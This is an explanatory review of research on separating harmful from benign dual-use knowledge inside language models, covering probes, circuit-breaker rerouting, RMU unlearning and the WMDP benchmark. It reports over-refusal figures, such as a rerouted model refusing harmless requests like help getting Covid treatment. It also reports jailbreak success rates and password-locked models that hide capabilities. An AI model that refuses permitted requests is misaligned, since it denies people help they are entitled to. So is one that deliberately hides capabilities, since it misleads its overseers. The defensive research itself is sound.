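# Dual-use knowledge and the search for harmful computation inside language models

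## Dual-use knowledge and three meanings of "harmful computation"

Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The standard example is virology, and another is the analysis of software flaws. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn much of this knowledge from their training text, and developers want a model to help a vaccine researcher without helping someone who hopes to start an outbreak. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Some researchers instead change the numbers a model computes as it processes and generates text, assuming that something in this computation is harmful and that a method can target it. It is not obvious what that could be, because the same knowledge of chemistry, code or persuasion serves both legitimate and harmful requests.

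Suppose one user asks for a tutorial that teaches web developers to find and repair flaws in a login system, and another asks for one that teaches attackers to exploit the same flaws. Both tutorials have to explain what makes a password easy to guess, what happens when a site doesn't limit failed logins, and how a site recognises a returning user. *Security Analysis of Web Applications Based on Gruyere* (2025) covers the weaknesses and their remedies (strict password rules, a cap on failed attempts, a second factor at login) in a single paragraph. It is hard to see how a paper could separate the two, since anyone who understands why a cap on failed attempts works also understands what an attacker can do without one.

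The overlap includes actions as well as facts. The testing tool in *Automated Testing of Broken Authentication Vulnerabilities in Web APIs with AuthREST* (2025) simulates password-guessing attacks to check whether a site has countermeasures, and its developers manually exploited the flaws it reported to confirm that they were real. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) sets out a course in which students explore whether a language model can find a flaw in a piece of code, exploit it and fix it. *SYNAPSE* (2026) describes an AI tutor for secure programming that includes a deliberately vulnerable web shop. Learners get feedback on their exploits, and most of the teaching effort goes into understanding and repairing each weakness. The two tutorials probably differ only near the end, where one covers writing and testing a patch and the other covers choosing targets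 and avoiding notice. Both tutorials are invented examples, so nobody has measured their overlap, but they seem to share most of their content.

Researchers have built many such pairs, some much more closely matched than others. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) define a dual-use concept as one that people can use in both harmful and benign contexts, and they collected 2,583 harmful-benign pairs over 68 concepts. Cybersecurity has the most pairs, 302, compared with 219 for social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information). One pair sets a request for a script that steals user data against a question about protecting user data on a network. They acknowledge that their benign halves lean towards defence and education. *The Safety Operator* (2026) uses closer pairs, such as a program that encrypts a user's file system and a piece of ransomware, where only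 the purpose differs. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), by contrast, a request to synthesise a toxin at home is paired with a request to store household cleaning chemicals safely. The two requests are worded alike but involve very little of the same knowledge. A method that tells them apart may only be detecting the difference in topic, which would not help with the login tutorials.

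### Internal states, directions, probes and steering

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models that researchers usually study. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, a list of typically several thousand numbers called the internal state, or activation. All the text before a token shapes its internal state, so the word "password" produces one vector in a sentence about resetting one's own password and a different one in a sentence about guessing someone else's. Without this dependence, researchers could not tell two uses of the same knowledge apart inside the model.

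A direction is a line in the space of internal states along which some property, such as harmfulness, varies. The simplest way to find one is to subtract averages. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, summarised the internal states for each request as a single vector, averaged the vectors within each group and subtracted:

v = (μ_harm − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harm − μ_harmless‖

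Here μ stands for a group's average, and the division scales the result to length one.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal states. This one scores a request x by taking the dot product of the direction v and the request's summary vector z(x), so s(x) = v · z(x). A higher score means more evidence of harm. Schwarz set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores of 100 further harmful requests, so that about 95 per cent of them scored above it, and counted any request above the threshold as harmful.

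A probe can score the harmful request above the harmless one in every matched pair even when no single threshold separates all the harmful requests from the harmless ones. Suppose the harmful request scores 5 and the harmless one 3 in one pair, while in another pair they score 9 and 7. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 5 also blocks the harmless request at 7.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the model's internal states to change what the model does. It replaces a state h with h + αv, where the sign and size of α set which way and how strongly the state is shifted. A probe only reads the states and leaves the model unchanged, so a successful probe does not show what drives the model's behaviour. As Schwarz points out, a classifier can recover a property from internal states even if the model does not use it.

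### From refusal training to internal states

Refusal training works on a model's input and output text. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. The paper illustrates the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, and the other opens by asking how to light the charge. OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full and refused the second. The opposite error is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Moving the boundary between compliance and refusal to reduce one error tends to increase the other.

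Users found wordings and other techniques, known as jailbreaks, that get a model past its refusal. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a refusal-trained open model of that year, complied with 12.4 per cent of harmful requests in plain form and with more than 80 per cent under each of the three strongest attacks. Two of those attacks need access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed service do not have, but the third does not.

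They argued that refusal training teaches the model to enter a state in which it declines, but that anyone who gets past the refusal can still reach the internal states that lead to a harmful answer. They also argued that these states do not depend on the attack that elicited the answer. If that is right, a defender can work on the states directly instead of trying to foresee every attack. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, also worked on internal states, but they hoped to produce a model that lacks hazardous knowledge and so cannot reveal it even when a jailbreak succeeds.

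OpenAI's own remedy still evaluated the model's text. Yuan and colleagues replaced the reward for refusing correctly with the product of two scores for the answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Each score is between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is.

### Three things a method might be aimed at

"Harmful computation" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement between researchers comes from not keeping them apart.

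"Harmful computation" can mean stored hazardous facts. Li and colleagues sort knowledge by hazard level. In cybersecurity, the fact that ransomware is a type of malware is general knowledge worth keeping. Reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form, is a precursor of the hazard, and the capability to attack a power grid is the hazard itself. They wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions about precursor knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to measure how much of it a model retains. A method aimed at stored facts would remove them from the model, so that no wording of a request could bring them out. This is called unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. One such method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), pushes the model's internal states towards a fixed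 random direction when it processes hazardous text. People who defend networks also use reverse engineering in their daily work, and Li and colleagues concede that removing dual-use knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest giving approved users access to the unrestricted model.

"Harmful computation" can also mean the model's judgement that a request is harmful. "Judgement" here means only an internal signal that differs between harmful requests and others. A method aimed at this signal would read it or strengthen its influence on the answer. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) provides some evidence that recognising a harmful request is distinct from refusing it. In models that skip some layers to save computation, harmful intent was already detectable in the internal states of earlier layers, yet running or skipping a single later layer could change whether the answer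 was safe. This does not show that the recognition is separate from knowledge of the topic, which is what the login tutorials would require.

Finally, "harmful computation" can mean the process of producing a harmful answer. A model writes one token at a time, and Zou and colleagues treat the sequence of internal states behind a harmful answer as a process that a defender can break at many points. Targeting this process would interrupt the answer as it forms, however the user phrased the request. Their main technique, representation rerouting, uses fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to turn the internal states behind harmful outputs away from their original direction.

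These targets lead to quite different results for the login tutorials. Removing the facts about login flaws would spoil both tutorials. A signal of harm may well distinguish the two requests, since one mentions attackers, but an attacker can ask for the developers' version. An interruption would have to come where the two tutorials diverge, and by then the reader has most of what an attacker would want to know.

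Methods that retrain the model to remove knowledge or interrupt a process usually start from two collections of examples. They disrupt the model's internal states on text in the target set, which the unlearning literature calls the forget set, and preserve them on text in the retain set. If the attackers' tutorial goes into the target set and the developers' tutorial into the retain set, then for much of the text the method has to disrupt the internal states on one sentence and preserve them on a nearly identical one.

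To measure how well a method copes with this, Kale and Harris use contextual separation. They grade a model's answers to benign questions about a concept for helpfulness and its answers to harmful questions about the same concept for harmfulness, both from 0 to 1, and subtract:

contextual separation = helpfulness on benign uses − harmfulness on harmful uses

A model that answers everything in full scores near zero, as does a model that gives no useful information about the concept. A model can score close to 1 only if it treats the two uses differently.

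### Content, context and intent

Which of these targets makes sense depends on where the harm in an exchange lies. Sometimes it lies in the content of the answer. Working exploit code for a specific flaw, for example, enables the attack no matter who asked for it. *WildSEEK* (2026) grades dual-use answers on this basis. An answer fails if it brings a harmful actor measurably closer to their goal, even if it includes a perfunctory line about responsible use.

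Harm can also lie in the context of a request. Testing the login page of a named company is ordinary work for a tester the company has hired, but the start of a break-in for anyone else. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) sorts 150 cybersecurity requests into 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk ones. Requests are often ambiguous because they lack information about authorisation or the target. Context also includes the system that receives the request. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) classifies each interaction relative to the AI agent's purpose, so similar behaviour can be legitimate for one agent and abusive for another.

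Intent is what the asker means to do with the answer. A program that encrypts all the files on a computer can protect the owner's data or hold a victim's data to ransom, and the code may be much the same. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model's answers change with expressed intent. Each of its 115 prompt sets contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task. The subject and level of detail are kept as constant as possible, so that a change in the answer reflects the change in intent.

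Schwarz combines the three in a formula, H = h(T, I, C), in which whether a request counts as harmful depends jointly on its text T, the intent I behind it and the context C of use. His example is malicious software, which one person analyses during an authorised response to an attack and another adapts for unauthorised release, using much the same vocabulary. The formula is conceptual, and nobody has estimated it. In its terms, a probe has access only to T, including any traces of I and C that the user has written into it, truthfully or not. Even a policy based mainly on content takes some account of intent. Under the rules that Yuan and colleagues describe, a model may give a general overview of how car thieves work, but it should refuse the same kind of overview to someone who has announced a plan to do harm.

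Researchers have drawn five broad conclusions about what a method can find inside a model. The most optimistic is that harmful output has its own internal process, which a method can intercept without affecting benign uses. A second is that hazardous and benign knowledge are so interwoven that no method can remove one and leave the other intact. A third is that the separable part is the model's judgement of harm, not the knowledge that a harmful answer draws on. A fourth is that ordinary training produces no clean separation, so developers have to train one in. The fifth is that harm depends on purposes and permissions the model has no access to, so no reading of its internal states could determine whether an output is harmful.

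## The view that harmful output has an internal process that can be intercepted

The clearest statement of this view is still the 2024 paper by Zou and colleagues, which responded to earlier defences that targeted individual attacks. Developers can train a model against a known attack, but the protection often fails against the next one, and the training tends to make the model worse at ordinary work. Filters on a model's input or output require extra computation, and skilled attackers get past them too. Harmful answers looked much easier to cover with examples than the endless inputs that might draw them out.

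Interception only works if, as Zou and colleagues claim, the internal states behind a harmful answer are much the same whichever attack produced it. Their evidence was indirect. They showed that a model resisted nine kinds of attack that its training had not targeted, but they did not compare the internal states that different attacks produce.

### Representation rerouting, step by step

Rerouting starts with two copies of the same model, one of which stays frozen as a reference. The other gets adapters, small sets of extra weights added to its existing layers, and training changes only those. At each step the procedure draws text from the target set and the retain set, runs all of it through both copies, and compares their internal states at chosen layers. Zou and colleagues used layers 10 and 20 in their two main test models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

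For a piece of text x_s from the target set, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

L_s = ReLU(cos(h_orig(x_s), h_new(x_s)))

where h_orig and h_new are the states of the frozen copy and the trained copy. The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU turns any negative number into zero. Suppose, in a space of only two dimensions, that the frozen copy's state is (3, 4). If the trained copy's state is also (3, 4), the loss is 1. If training has turned it to (4, −3), which is at right angles, the loss is 0. Turning it all the way round to (−3, −4) gives a cosine of −1, which ReLU clips to 0, so there is no reward for going past a right angle.

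The loss does not specify where the state should go instead. In Llama-3-8B a state has 4,096 numbers, which leaves 4,095 dimensions at right angles to the original, and training may settle on any direction within them. The later layers then receive a state they can't use, and the answer often breaks down into nonsense. Zou and colleagues considered sending the states towards a refusal, or towards the marker that ends an answer, but left that for later work. They also tried RMU's fixed random direction, but with Llama-3 the training did not converge.

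For a piece of text x_r from the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two copies' states:

L_r = ‖h_orig(x_r) − h_new(x_r)‖₂

This is zero only if the state keeps both its direction and its length. The total loss is a weighted sum of the two:

L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, with c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. For Llama-3, α was 10 and T was 150. The weight on disrupting the target states starts at 10 and falls to 7.5 halfway through training and 5 at the end, while the weight on protecting the retained states rises from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. The run took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

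Neither loss defines harm, so what the method treats as harmful depends entirely on how someone sorted the examples. If a developer put cake recipes in the target set and weapon instructions in the retain set, the same procedure would aim to produce a model that breaks down when it writes about cakes. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends largely on how precisely the data bring out the states the developer wants to target. They also count this flexibility as an advantage, since a developer could use the same procedure to stop a model from giving out private information or copyrighted text.

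### What goes into the two sets

Zou and colleagues built the target set by prompting a language model without safety training to write short harmful requests and harmful answers in many categories. They then removed anything worded too much like the harmful requests in HarmBench, the collection they planned to test the result on.

Llama-3 posed an extra problem because its developers had already trained it to refuse. When such a model reads a harmful request followed by a harmful answer, its internal states probably reflect both the answer and the refusal it would have given. Rerouting those states could damage the refusal and miss the states that matter once an attacker has bypassed it. Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful answers without the requests, which cut average attack success from 5.8 to 2.5 per cent across six test conditions. They also added examples of proper refusals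 to the retain set. Leaving these out lowered attack success further, to 0.6 per cent, but made the model less capable.

Removing the requests from these examples matters for dual-use knowledge because it also removes the asker and any stated purpose, so the model can learn only from the content of the answers. Without its request, the attackers' login tutorial would open with the same paragraphs on weak passwords and failed logins that developers need in theirs.

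The retain set also contained UltraChat, a large collection of ordinary instructional conversations, and XSTest, which includes 250 harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Ordinary conversations rarely touch on alarming subjects, so if the retain set held only those, training could reduce both losses by rerouting any text that mentions killing, drugs or explosives. But 250 prompts are a small sample of everything that sounds dangerous and isn't. And once XSTest is part of the training data, it can no longer serve as an independent test of over-refusal for that model.

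### Results on attacks and general ability

On Llama-3-8B, average attack success fell from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent over ten test conditions, one with plain requests and nine with attacks. The three attacks that had succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time now succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, a graded test of conversation with a maximum of 10, fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8 to 68.3. On Mistral-7B, which complied with most harmful requests even in plain form, average attack success fell from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent. Zou and colleagues also tested a version of Mistral that its developers had trained against one specific attack. Its average attack success was still 31.7 per cent, and its MT-Bench score was 6.00, compared with 7.60 for the ordinary model.

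The method also worked on a model acting as an agent, which carries out tasks by calling software tools. Llama-3 complied with 58 per cent of harmful tool-use requests before rerouting and 8 per cent after.

These were large improvements for mid-2024. The capability scores are averages over general tests, so they measure dual-use knowledge less well than they seem to. A model could become much less useful to a penetration tester or a toxicologist while its scores changed by less than half a point.

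Zou and colleagues also looked at when the rerouted model's internal states diverge from the original's. They gave both versions the opening words of a harmful answer. In Llama-3, the states had diverged by layer 10 while the model was still reading those words. In one Mistral example, they diverged later, after the model had begun to write. Early divergence is good for security, but it doesn't fit well with the idea of interrupting harm as it forms. The opening words named a dangerous product and promised instructions, but contained none yet. The model seems to have reacted to the kind of answer that was coming, and many legitimate answers on dual-use subjects begin in a similar way.

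### Harm categories and probes

If a single internal process produced all harmful output, and rerouting intercepted it, a developer's choice of harmful training examples shouldn't matter much. Zou and colleagues tested this by splitting their harmful training examples into six categories, training a separate model on each, and attacking every model in all six. With Llama-3, each model was well protected in its own category, but its protection in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to its training examples. Protection generalized better from the broad category of harmful and illegal activities than from cybercrime.

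This counts against the strong version of the view, in which one "harm" process serves every subject, but doesn't rule it out. A shared process could exist even if narrow examples fail to isolate it. When the target set contains only cybercrime, training can reduce the loss by disrupting either whatever makes the text harmful or whatever makes it about computers, and the retain set may not contain enough innocent text about computers to prevent the second. The results on Mistral were also more favourable to this view, with protection carrying over fairly well from one category to another. Still, a developer who uses rerouting on Llama-3 can't assume that examples from one field will give protection in another.

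Another experiment by Zou and colleagues bears on whether rerouting intercepts a process. They left the model unchanged and trained probes on the same two sets of examples to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. The probe checked each token as the model wrote it, and if it flagged any token, a refusal replaced the answer. For a fair comparison, they set the probes' thresholds so that the system refused harmless requests about as often as the rerouted model did. Averaged over five test conditions, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded 32.6 per cent of the time with the original model, 9.0 per cent with a linear probe, 6.8 per cent with a small neural network as the probe, and 3.1 per cent with rerouting.

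The better probe achieved nearly nine-tenths of the reduction that rerouting achieved, without intervening in any process. On Mistral it did slightly better than rerouting against two of the attacks. The attackers did not know about the probes, and Zou and colleagues warn that an attacker who did could target them directly, so the probes' figures may overstate how well they work. But the result suggests that most of rerouting's benefit comes from a difference between harmful and harmless text that could already be read from the original model. This would be true whether the difference is part of a process that produces harm or only reflects the model's recognition of it.

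### Refusals of harmless requests

Zou and colleagues note that they studied only single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message and gets one answer, and that their method targets content a model should never produce. Some material fits that description, but most dual-use knowledge doesn't, because by definition some people have good reason to ask for it. The method's effect on borderline requests is therefore more informative than its effect on plainly harmful ones.

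Within days of the release of the code and models, outside researchers ran the rerouted Llama-3 on prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests designed to resemble harmful ones. The rerouted model refused 38.5 per cent of them, compared with 4 per cent for the original. Other models of the time also refused few of the prompts, with Claude 3 Opus refusing 9 per cent and GPT-4o 1.5 per cent.

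Refusals rose much less on ordinary conversations. Zou and colleagues tested 500 requests from WildChat, a record of real exchanges with ChatGPT, and found that refusals rose from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent. The outside researchers repeated this on 200 WildChat requests and found a similar rise, from 5.5 to 9 per cent. Claude 3 Opus refused about 20 per cent of requests in both tests, far more than the rerouted model.

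Both measurements appear to be sound, but they cover different kinds of requests. The outside researchers read the WildChat requests that models had refused and found that most of the disagreement between models concerned copyrighted characters and requests for clarification. Few of the requests were close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous, so a model could judge borderline requests badly and still score well. OR-Bench consists almost entirely of borderline requests, and rerouting caused more than a third of the harmless ones to be treated as dangerous.

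Individual cases give some idea of what the rerouted model refused. It turned down a user who asked for help getting treatment for Covid and added that they wanted to do it without breaking the law. Another user mentioned a neighbour who dealt drugs and liked guns, without asking for anything. The original Llama-3 sympathised, while the rerouted version replied that it could not help with illegal activities. The rerouted model was not just matching words, since it also refused harmful requests in French and a euphemistic request to kill someone. It had learned to recognise the subject of a message from its meaning, but had learned much less about what the user wanted to know.

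This also affects how to read the headline result, because a defender can always make attacks fail more often by making the model refuse more requests. Zou and colleagues controlled for this on WildChat, where the change barely shows. Some of the fall in attack success from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent probably came from the model refusing more readily, although it is hard to say how much.

### Moving the boundary with better examples

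If the examples determine where the boundary falls, better examples should improve it. To test this, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, first retrained several open models with standard rerouting, adding harmful multi-turn conversations to the target set. On Llama-3-8B, this cut the success rate of the most successful of three multi-turn attacks from 58.5 to 16.5 per cent, but refusals on OR-Bench rose from 8 to 36 per cent, close to the figure from the outside check. Their plots of the models' internal states showed that the states for some harmless borderline requests lay among the harmful ones, so rerouting disrupted both.

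Their remedy was to add 500 borderline requests with helpful answers to the retain set, along with a third loss that pushes the states behind refusals to right angles with the states behind the borderline answers. The loss acts on refusals because the retain set contains refusals of harmful requests, and the rerouted harmful states tend to end up near the states behind those refusals. The table shows the effect of each step on Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent.

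| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Success of one multi-turn attack | Refusals on OR-Bench | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| Rerouting with single-turn harmful examples | 63.0 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Multi-turn harmful examples added | 15.5 | 34.0 | 20.4 |
| Borderline harmless examples added | 15.5 | 6.3 | 18.0 |
| Separating loss added | 17.5 | 5.3 | 10.4 |

The borderline examples cut refusals on OR-Bench from 34 to 6.3 per cent without weakening protection against this attack. This is the best evidence that rerouting need not make a model refuse everything that sounds dangerous. However, the examples came from the same source as the OR-Bench test, although Lu and colleagues filtered out overlapping prompts. On XSTest, whose prompts people wrote by hand, the examples alone made little difference, and the third loss accounted for most of the reduction in refusals.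 Using many more borderline examples reduced refusals further but made attacks succeed much more often.

For dual-use knowledge, it matters most what kind of borderline request the model learned to answer. One of Lu and colleagues' examples is a question about how methamphetamine harms the body. It shares a subject with a request for a synthesis route, but a good answer contains no chemistry that a manufacturer could use. Their results show that rerouting can train a model to distinguish a dangerous request from a harmless one on the same dangerous subject. The login tutorials would be a harder test, because the harmful and harmless answers share most of their content.

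### Whether the states depend on the route

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) directly tested the claim that harmful states do not depend on the attack in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They took harmful answers that models had given at the end of longer conversations, kept the words of each answer fixed, and varied how much of the preceding conversation was included. The internal states behind the answer were closer to those of harmless text when the whole conversation was included, and moved towards those of harmful text when a single direct request replaced it. Probes that classified single-turn examples with at least 99.7 per cent accuracy labelled much of the answer harmless when it followed the conversation. The close analysis covered only five conversations. In a larger automated test, 54.2 per cent of multi-turn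 attacks on the rerouted Llama-3 succeeded, only slightly fewer than on the original model.

Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations, so this does not overturn their results, but it undercuts their reason for expecting the method to withstand attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Lu and colleagues showed that adding multi-turn examples restores much of the protection, but rerouting was supposed to spare defenders from having to add examples for each new kind of attack.

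With rerouting, stopping attacks also conflicts with serving legitimate users. A defender can tell a legitimate use of a fact from a harmful one only if the internal state varies with the preceding text. But the argument for rerouting assumes that the state behind a harmful answer stays the same whatever came before it. If a sentence explaining how attackers exploit a missing login limit always produced the same state, rerouting could block it in every attack, but would also block it in a tutorial for developers. If context can change the state enough for rerouting to allow the tutorial, an attacker can try to supply the same context.

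### Later tests and current uses

Rerouting has continued to work fairly well against single-turn attacks on newer models. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Across six kinds of jailbreak, attacks succeeded on average 7.8 per cent of the time on Llama and 6.6 per cent on Qwen, although one kind still succeeded 40 and 32 per cent of the time. Scores on mathematics and programming were similar to those of the other trained models. Adding training in which the model first names any unsafe concept in a request barely changed the average success rates, which were then 7.0 and 6.4 per cent.

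The rerouted model sometimes responded to harmful prompts with garbled text. This happened with 14.5 per cent of plain harmful requests and 100 per cent of harmful prompts encoded in one particular way. Garbled text is useless to an attacker, so in one sense the method is working as designed. But a legitimate user whose request triggers the rerouting may get the same nonsense, with no explanation. The 100 per cent figure is also ambiguous, because the model may have been reacting to the encoding rather than the harm. Finding out would require testing harmless prompts in the same encoding.

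Rerouting did much worse on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Lu and colleagues applied the standard version to an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and compliance with harmful requests fell only from 55.4 to 52.8 per cent. Their own variant reduced it to 13.3 per cent. They suggest that such models may organise their internal states differently, but they did not test this. The failure matters because most frontier models are now reasoning models, while the successes of 2024 came from models that answer directly.

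More recent work tends to use rerouting as one safeguard among several, or as an obstacle for testing other techniques. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models whose developers filtered hazardous material out of the training text so that the models would learn less of it. Some versions add rerouting, and one combines strong filtering, rerouting and training that perturbs the model's internal states. The developers report that this version has state-of-the-art tamper resistance, meaning that someone with the model's weights would find it unusually hard to undo the safeguards.

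*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) comes closest to showing what remains in a model after rerouting. The researchers used models that hide a capability unless the user gives a password, and tried to recover the capability without the password. A fixed edit to the model's internal states recovered 99 per cent of the hidden performance. When the researchers rerouted the states that occur without the password, the same edit recovered nothing, apparently because the rerouting acts every time the model runs and undoes the edit later in the computation.

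In this experiment, rerouting blocked knowledge in one context while leaving it available in another, as a dual-use safeguard would have to do. But the password marked the two contexts unmistakably, and the model had already learned to behave differently in each. The capability also remained intact. With the password, accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original model's ceiling, and removing the rerouting adapter restored the ordinary password-locked model.

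## The view that hazardous and benign knowledge cannot be cut apart

Real requests contain no marker of harmful context as clear as a password, so a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge must first decide which knowledge is dangerous. Some researchers doubt that anyone can remove such knowledge cleanly. They think hazardous and benign tasks share so many facts, words and lines of reasoning that an edit to one will affect the other.

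Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, traces the overlap to how models learn. A model learns by predicting the next token, so it tends to form similar internal states for texts that use similar language. Early and middle layers mostly handle vocabulary, syntax and general concepts, and two uses of the same knowledge diverge mainly in the later layers. Models also represent more features than they have dimensions, so a single weight serves many unrelated concepts. This suggests that an edit could do damage even in subjects unrelated to the hazard. Ronchetti did not measure how close the harmful and benign states lie, and describes the boundary between them as a qualitative notion.

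Another argument, which doesn't depend on how models store knowledge, is that many hazardous procedures consist largely of steps that are harmless by themselves. If a developer removes a procedure but leaves the steps, a model that reasons well may be able to work it out again. Removing the steps too would prevent this, but legitimate users need that knowledge. A model that didn't know how viruses enter cells, for example, could hardly help someone design a vaccine. The argument is weaker for isolated facts, such as one person's home address, which a model could lose without losing anything else of value.

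### How WMDP's developers chose what to remove

Li and colleagues had to separate hazardous from benign knowledge in dual-use subjects when they built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) question set in March 2024. They reduced the original 4,157 questions to 3,668 in the published version, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. Specialists first outlined how an attacker might proceed, for instance from choosing a pathogen to building and testing it, then wrote questions that would come up along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

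In biology, the lowest of the three hazard levels is textbook knowledge, such as what mitochondria do. The middle level is expert virology, including reverse genetics (reconstructing viruses from genetic material), and the highest is a recipe for smallpox. Li and colleagues could not publish questions about the highest level without helping attackers, so they wrote questions about the middle one. They proposed removing middle-level knowledge from models, expecting this to remove much of the highest level too.

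Li and colleagues preferred knowledge that is mainly useful for attack. They left laboratory safety protocols out of the benchmark because removing them from a model would make it worse at helping people work safely. But more than a sixth of the biology questions concern viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this research has significant benefits for gene therapy. They included it because they thought that wide public access would bring little benefit and might do harm. A gene therapist could reasonably disagree with this judgement about who needs the knowledge.

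Li and colleagues' plan to weaken a model's grasp of bioweapons by removing expert virology can work only if the two are linked. There is some evidence that they are, since unlearning also removed knowledge tested by a private set of especially hazardous biology questions. But the same kind of link makes clean removal difficult, because expert virology is also linked to introductory virology, and it is hard to see why the damage would spread only to the more dangerous material.

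### RMU and its random target

RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues tested on WMDP, resembles representation rerouting in having one loss for each set of examples. For text in the forget set, the loss is

L_forget = average over tokens t of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

where h_new(t) is the edited model's internal state at one chosen layer, u is a random vector of length one that stays the same throughout training, and c sets how far out the target lies. On the retain set, the loss is the squared distance between the edited model's states and those of a frozen copy, much as in rerouting.

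The total loss is L = L_forget + αL_retain. For Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, Li and colleagues computed the losses at layer 7 with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200, and changed weights only in that layer and the two before it. Rerouting allows a harmful state to take any direction at right angles to its original one, whereas RMU pushes the state of every token in hazardous text towards the same point. Later layers then receive much the same vector whatever the text was about, so little information about its content reaches them.

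The first version of the method, called CUT, steered the model's states on hazardous text in a direction meant to make them resemble those of a novice. Further tests showed that a random direction worked just as well. CUT worked because it made the states much larger than normal, and the later layers could not process them. Li and colleagues therefore dropped the novice direction and renamed the method.

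RMU trains the model to break down on text that resembles the forget set. It doesn't locate dangerous knowledge inside the model, so its precision depends on the examples, as rerouting's does. The biology forget set consisted of published research papers that the specialists had used to write the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub and kept only passages that a language model rated as highly detailed about attack techniques. Their search terms included "fuzzing", the practice of feeding a program unexpected input to expose faults, which defenders do routinely.

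### What the average score concealed

Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity, but not chemistry, in three open models. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to measure how much general knowledge the models kept. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before and after unlearning. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
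|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
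| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU's result was a clear advance by the standards of early 2024. Of three older unlearning methods tested on Zephyr, the one that removed the most hazardous biology knowledge still left the model's biology score at 43.8 per cent. It also cut the MMLU score to 51.2 per cent and the conversation score from 7.33 to 1.43 out of 10, while RMU left the conversation score at 7.10.

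But after unlearning, Zephyr and Yi did no better than chance on virology, and all three models lost much of their knowledge of computer security. These losses barely change the overall MMLU score because each subject is a small part of the test. If all 57 subjects counted equally, Zephyr's losses in virology and computer security would together lower its average by only 0.8 points.

RMU can remove virology from a model while keeping most of its college biology and college computer science. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues also removed physics with little effect on mathematics. The method failed at a finer scale, where it did not separate hazardous virology from introductory virology. Most dual-use knowledge needs to be separated at that scale or a finer one. Li and colleagues reported these losses themselves and described them as a sign that the method unlearns too much.

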